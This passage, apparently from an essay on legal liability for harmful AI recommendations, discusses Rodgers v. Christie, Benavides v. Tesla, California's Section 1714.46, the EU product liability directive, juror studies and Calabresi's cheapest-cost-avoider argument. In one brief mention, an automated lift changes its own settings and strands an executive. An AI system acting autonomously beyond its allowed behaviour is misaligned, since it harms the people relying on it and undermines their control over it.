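B could also lose before a court considers any of this, because American courts disagree about whether software is a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued the foundation behind a bail risk tool after a recently released defendant allegedly killed her son. A federal appeals court rejected her claim, holding that the tool was not a product under New Jersey law because the foundation did not distribute it commercially and because the tool provided information and guidance.

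| Claim | When a bad objective counts against the defendant | B's main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's negligence | Only if a competent doctor would not have relied on the score | The doctor may have had no reason to doubt it |
| Employer's liability for staff | Only if an employee was negligent | A good excuse for the doctor also protects the hospital |
| Hospital's own negligence | If a careful hospital would have chosen differently or checked | The evidence is in the hospital's files |
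| Product liability | If the target made the design unsafe, or the developer gave no adequate warning | The court may decide that software isn't a product |

B has to prove causation in all four.

### "The doctor should have stopped it"

A developer can admit that its system pursued the wrong objective and still blame the doctor for following the recommendation. If a court accepts that the doctor's failure to refuse was a superseding cause, one that breaks the causal link between the wrong objective and the patient's injury, the developer pays nothing.

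Courts are usually reluctant to accept this argument when the later act was a foreseeable result of the earlier fault. A developer that builds a ranking for doctors to follow can expect them to follow it. The developer would have a better argument against Novak, who knew about the fault, but even he did what the software recommended.

Comparative fault gives a jury the less drastic option of assigning each party a percentage of the fault. State law then determines who pays what. Suppose B's losses are $1 million and the jury puts 60 per cent of the fault on the doctor and 40 per cent on the developer. In states where each party pays only its own share, the developer owes $400,000, and B can't recover any part of the remaining $600,000 that the doctor and his insurer are unable to pay. Under joint liability, she can collect the whole $1 million from the developer, which then has to pursue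 the doctor for his share.

Statements meant to reassure legislators can affect who pays when a recommendation causes harm. In its April 2026 analysis of AB 2575, the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment quotes a coalition of employers and industry groups as saying that health professionals using AI "retain full oversight and responsibility". A developer could repeat that sentence to a jury when arguing that the nurse deserves most of the blame. If the jury agreed, she would become a moral crumple zone and lose money as well as her reputation.

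The same analysis mentions a nurse on a telephone advice line who followed a protocol suggested by an algorithm and told a patient the problem was benign. The patient had pneumonia and failing lungs and kidneys, and died several days later. A jury would want to know what the nurse heard on the phone, but also whether her employer allowed her to deviate from the protocol and how much time she had for the call.

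### How a jury divided the fault in Benavides v. Tesla

A recent case shows how a jury can divide fault between a manufacturer and the person who was supposed to supervise its product. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida. He had switched on Autopilot, which keeps the car in its lane and adjusts its speed but requires the driver to watch the road. Autopilot had limited the car to 45 miles per hour, so he pressed the accelerator and reached 62. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and seriously injuring him.

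McGee had little excuse. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), he admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. He also said he had known it was his job, not the car's, to react to a stop sign.

The order also contains facts that look bad for Tesla. The owner's manual said that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on a two-lane country road. The car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Chevrolet but did not sound an alarm or brake. McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in the three months he had owned the car. He often restored Autopilot by pulling over and shifting into Park, then Drive. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict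 his use of the feature.

The plaintiffs, Benavides Leon's family and Angulo, argued that the car should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, monitored their attention with a camera, and braked for obstacles outside its lane. They also said Tesla's warnings were inadequate. *Benavides v. Tesla*, an article by WSHB, a law firm that defends companies, explains that the judge let the jury decide under both of Florida's tests whether the design was defective.

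Tesla (2025) argued in a motion after the trial that McGee was the *sole* cause of the crash. It said that he had overridden the car's speed control and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs' experts thought McGee had become complacent and was confused about what Autopilot could do. If so, the design partly caused his inattention, so it is difficult to treat his inattention as a separate cause.

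In August 2025, the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that McGee had already settled a separate case and was not a defendant. The jury valued the parents' loss at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and Angulo's at $70 million, according to Tesla's motion.

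| | Loss found by the jury | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Total compensation | $129 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages | | $200 million |
| Total owed by Tesla | | $242.57 million |

McGee's share of the fault reduced the compensation Tesla owed by about $86 million. It did not reduce the punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant, not repair a loss. Punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of the total and are the part most likely to shrink. Tesla says Florida law caps them at three times the compensation it owes, which would lower them to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

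It also mattered that the victims were bystanders. Marquette Law School notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the drivers themselves. Most states bar claims by people who are mostly to blame for their own injuries, so a driver whom a jury found 67 per cent responsible would recover nothing there. Patients are in a better position because a doctor's share of the fault does not count as theirs.

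The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The plaintiffs replied in September that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

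Lawyers will probably cite the case in disputes about recommendation software, but it is only partly comparable. The plaintiffs complained about where Tesla allowed drivers to use Autopilot and how poorly it kept them attentive, and nobody claimed that it had the wrong objective. McGee, who was searching for his phone, could have discovered the danger by looking up, whereas Lee could have read B's chart with full attention and found nothing wrong with the ranking. A jury that assigned him 67 per cent of the fault should therefore assign her far less.

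Tesla's 23 recorded strikeouts have a closer parallel in hospitals. If a developer can see doctors repeatedly correcting its ranking for the same group of patients and doesn't change the ranking's target, it would find it hard to claim that it didn't know about the problem.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that large verdicts of this kind deter companies from adding safety features, because a company that offers one feature can then be sued for not offering more. Curley (2026) reports in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* that an association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products. Both sides have an obvious interest. The Chamber's argument is weaker when a model was trained to predict the wrong target, because the developer can train the same kind of model on the same data to predict something else,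 without inventing a new feature.

### New rules in California and the EU

Under Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The manufacturer of Matthias's lift, which stranded an executive after changing its own settings, could not defend itself in a Californian lawsuit by saying that the lift had acted autonomously.

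The section doesn't make anyone automatically liable. B would still have to prove negligence or a defect, and the developer could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or someone else's fault. The section also helps her less than it might seem, because a system with the wrong target does what its developer built it to do. The developer's natural defence is that the doctor should have overridden the system. AB 2575 would have barred the strongest version of that defence, but the governor vetoed the bill.

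The EU has gone further on product liability with Directive 2024/2853, which will apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive settles the argument over whether software is a product by counting it as one, including AI systems. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

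An injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the injured person shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

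The directive also bars a manufacturer from paying victims less because a third party contributed to the harm. Under that rule, Tesla would have owed the victims the full $129 million in compensation and could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee. Tesla's total bill might still have been lower, because European courts seldom award punitive damages. A developer would likewise have to compensate B in full even if her doctor should have refused the recommendation.

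The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. If Ines's client fell because he had 8 hours of care instead of 20, he might have a claim for his injuries. Carmen Arroyo, whose son lost the chance of an apartment because of a screening report, would have no claim under the directive.

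The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume that a company's fault had influenced what an AI system did, once a claimant had shown that the company broke a relevant duty. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People who follow or refuse recommendations may not have lost much, because according to its preamble, the proposal did not need to cover cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a human then assessed the situation and acted, so B would have had to rely on ordinary national law anyway.

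### How jurors might judge a doctor who disagrees

A doctor has to decide whether to override an automated recommendation before any appeals court can rule on her choice, so she has to guess how a jury would see it. Several experiments have tested how members of the public judge such decisions.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave about 2,000 American adults one of four stories. In each, an AI system recommended either standard or unusual treatment, a doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants judged doctors who accepted advice to give standard treatment more favourably than doctors who rejected it, but they did not similarly favour doctors who rejected advice to give unusual treatment and gave standard treatment instead.

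In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues told participants about a patient who was suing a radiologist for a missed diagnosis. One group of 652 read about a brain bleed, and another group of 682 read about cancer. The researchers varied whether an AI system had also examined the scan and what it had found.

| What the AI system did | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
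|---|---|---|
| There was no AI system | 56% | 65% |
| It missed the problem too | 50% | 64% |
| It found the problem and the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

An AI system that made the same mistake didn't clearly protect the radiologist, but disagreeing with one that was right hurt her case considerably. Some participants also learned that half of the system's alerts were false alarms. This lowered the share siding with the patient from 73 to about 49 per cent in the brain bleed case, but made much less difference in the cancer case.

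The effect on a cautious radiologist could be large. Suppose losing a case costs her 100, every missed bleed leads to a trial, and reporting a bleed, real or not, costs her 5 in extra work. If the AI system has flagged the scan, a miss has an expected cost of 73, so she should report a bleed whenever she thinks its probability is above 5/73, or about 7 per cent. If the system has found nothing, the expected cost is 50 and the threshold rises to 5/50, or 10 per cent. If she puts a patient's risk at 8 per cent, having already accounted for the AI's finding, her legal interest is to report a bleed when the system flagged the scan but not when it found nothing. This is the same kind of distortion as in the earlier threshold calculation, except that it would come from jurors instead of a manager.

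These experiments suggest that a doctor has a selfish reason to follow a ranking that has the wrong target. If her hospital has made the ranking routine, jurors may well see following it as standard care. If she goes against the ranking by giving the place to B, and A then has a stroke, the jury will hear that she rejected the routine advice. If she follows the ranking and B is harmed, she can say that she followed the hospital's usual practice.

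Telling jurors about error rates might even make things worse for the doctor. A developer can truthfully say that its model predicts cost accurately, and jurors could take this as evidence that she was foolish to disagree with it. Her lawyer would have to explain that the accuracy figures are for predictions of spending.

Jurors may also tend to focus on the human when a person and a machine both fail. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about crashes involving cars with shared control and found that they blamed the driver more. The jury in Benavides also put more of the blame on the driver, although it had much more evidence about both sides than the study's participants did.

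None of these experiments reproduces a trial. Participants read short stories, heard no competing experts and did not deliberate for days. None of them judged a doctor who knew that the software was pursuing the wrong goal. Most malpractice claims also never reach a jury. Doctors may still practise defensively because of what they believe jurors think.

### Who can change the objective most cheaply?

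Since the doctor often can't change the target, many people would prefer to make someone else pay. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave a general argument for this in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that, to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them, society should place losses on whoever can avoid them most cheaply, because that party will then have a reason to take worthwhile precautions.

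When a system pursues the wrong target, the doctor will seldom be the person best able to prevent the harm. A developer can correct the target for every customer at once, whereas doctors have to find the errors patient by patient, if they can find them at all. The usual objection to holding developers liable is that doctors will take less care if someone else pays for their mistakes.

A hospital that chose the target itself is a good test of both arguments. Suppose a developer sells a model that can predict total cost, avoidable cost or the number of chronic conditions, and the hospital chooses total cost. About 1,000 patients a year fall near the cut-off. The wrong target leads to 20 avoidable emergency stays among them, each costing $20,000 in treatment and harm to the patient.

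| Precaution | Yearly cost | Emergency stays avoided | Value of avoiding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital changes and tests the target | $30,000 | 16 of 20 | $320,000 |
| Doctors study every chart, old target | $60,000 | 5 of 20 | $100,000 |
| Doctors study every chart, new target | $60,000 | 1 of the remaining 4 | $20,000 |

If only the doctors pay for the harm, they have a reason to study every chart, but 15 patients still end up in emergency care. If the hospital pays, it has a reason to change the target, which reduces that number to 4, and studying every chart is no longer worth the expense. Some of the decline in doctors' care that critics fear would therefore be an improvement, because the doctors were compensating at great expense for the hospital's bad choice of target.

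The reply is stronger when a check is quick and only the doctor can make it. The model uses last year's insurance claims, so its recommendation can't reflect a cancer diagnosis the patient received yesterday. A doctor who faces no consequences might not bother to look. But making the hospital liable for the target doesn't require excusing a doctor who misses an obvious diagnosis. B could still sue for negligence, and the hospital would normally have to pay for an employee's mistake, so it would want its doctors to stay alert. Malpractice insurers also pay most awards, so doctors' care already depends heavily on professional pride, reputation and fear of losing their licence.

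Liability can give a hospital a reason to prevent harm without giving it a reason to choose a good method. For example, the hospital could try to keep doctors alert by punishing every override that turns out badly, which would recreate the fear that stops people from refusing recommendations.

The hospital's choice of target shouldn't always clear the developer of responsibility. If the developer's menu said only "standard risk score (recommended)", the hospital had no real opportunity to compare targets, and the developer could have explained the options to all its customers for almost nothing. The developer should then bear at least part of the loss. The case against the hospital is much stronger if the menu clearly described the three targets and warned that total cost understates need among people with poor access to care. In either case, a contract can shift the loss by making one party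 reimburse the other, so the party that finally pays may be the one with less bargaining power rather than the one that can fix the target.

The new EU directive doesn't follow this division exactly. It treats a company that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer, but choosing a menu option probably doesn't count. B could therefore sue the developer over a target that the hospital selected, and the developer would reply that its product was safe with a different setting. Her claim against the hospital would depend on national law.

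Calabresi's argument also works only if the party that causes the harm pays for it. B is unusual because she knows she was ranked second. Most patients who miss out never learn that they were considered, and those who do must still prove causation. If each of the 20 emergency stays has a one in 50 chance of leading to compensation, the hospital can expect to pay about $8,000 a year for $400,000 of harm. Changing the target costs $30,000, so a hospital that worried only about lawsuits would not change it.
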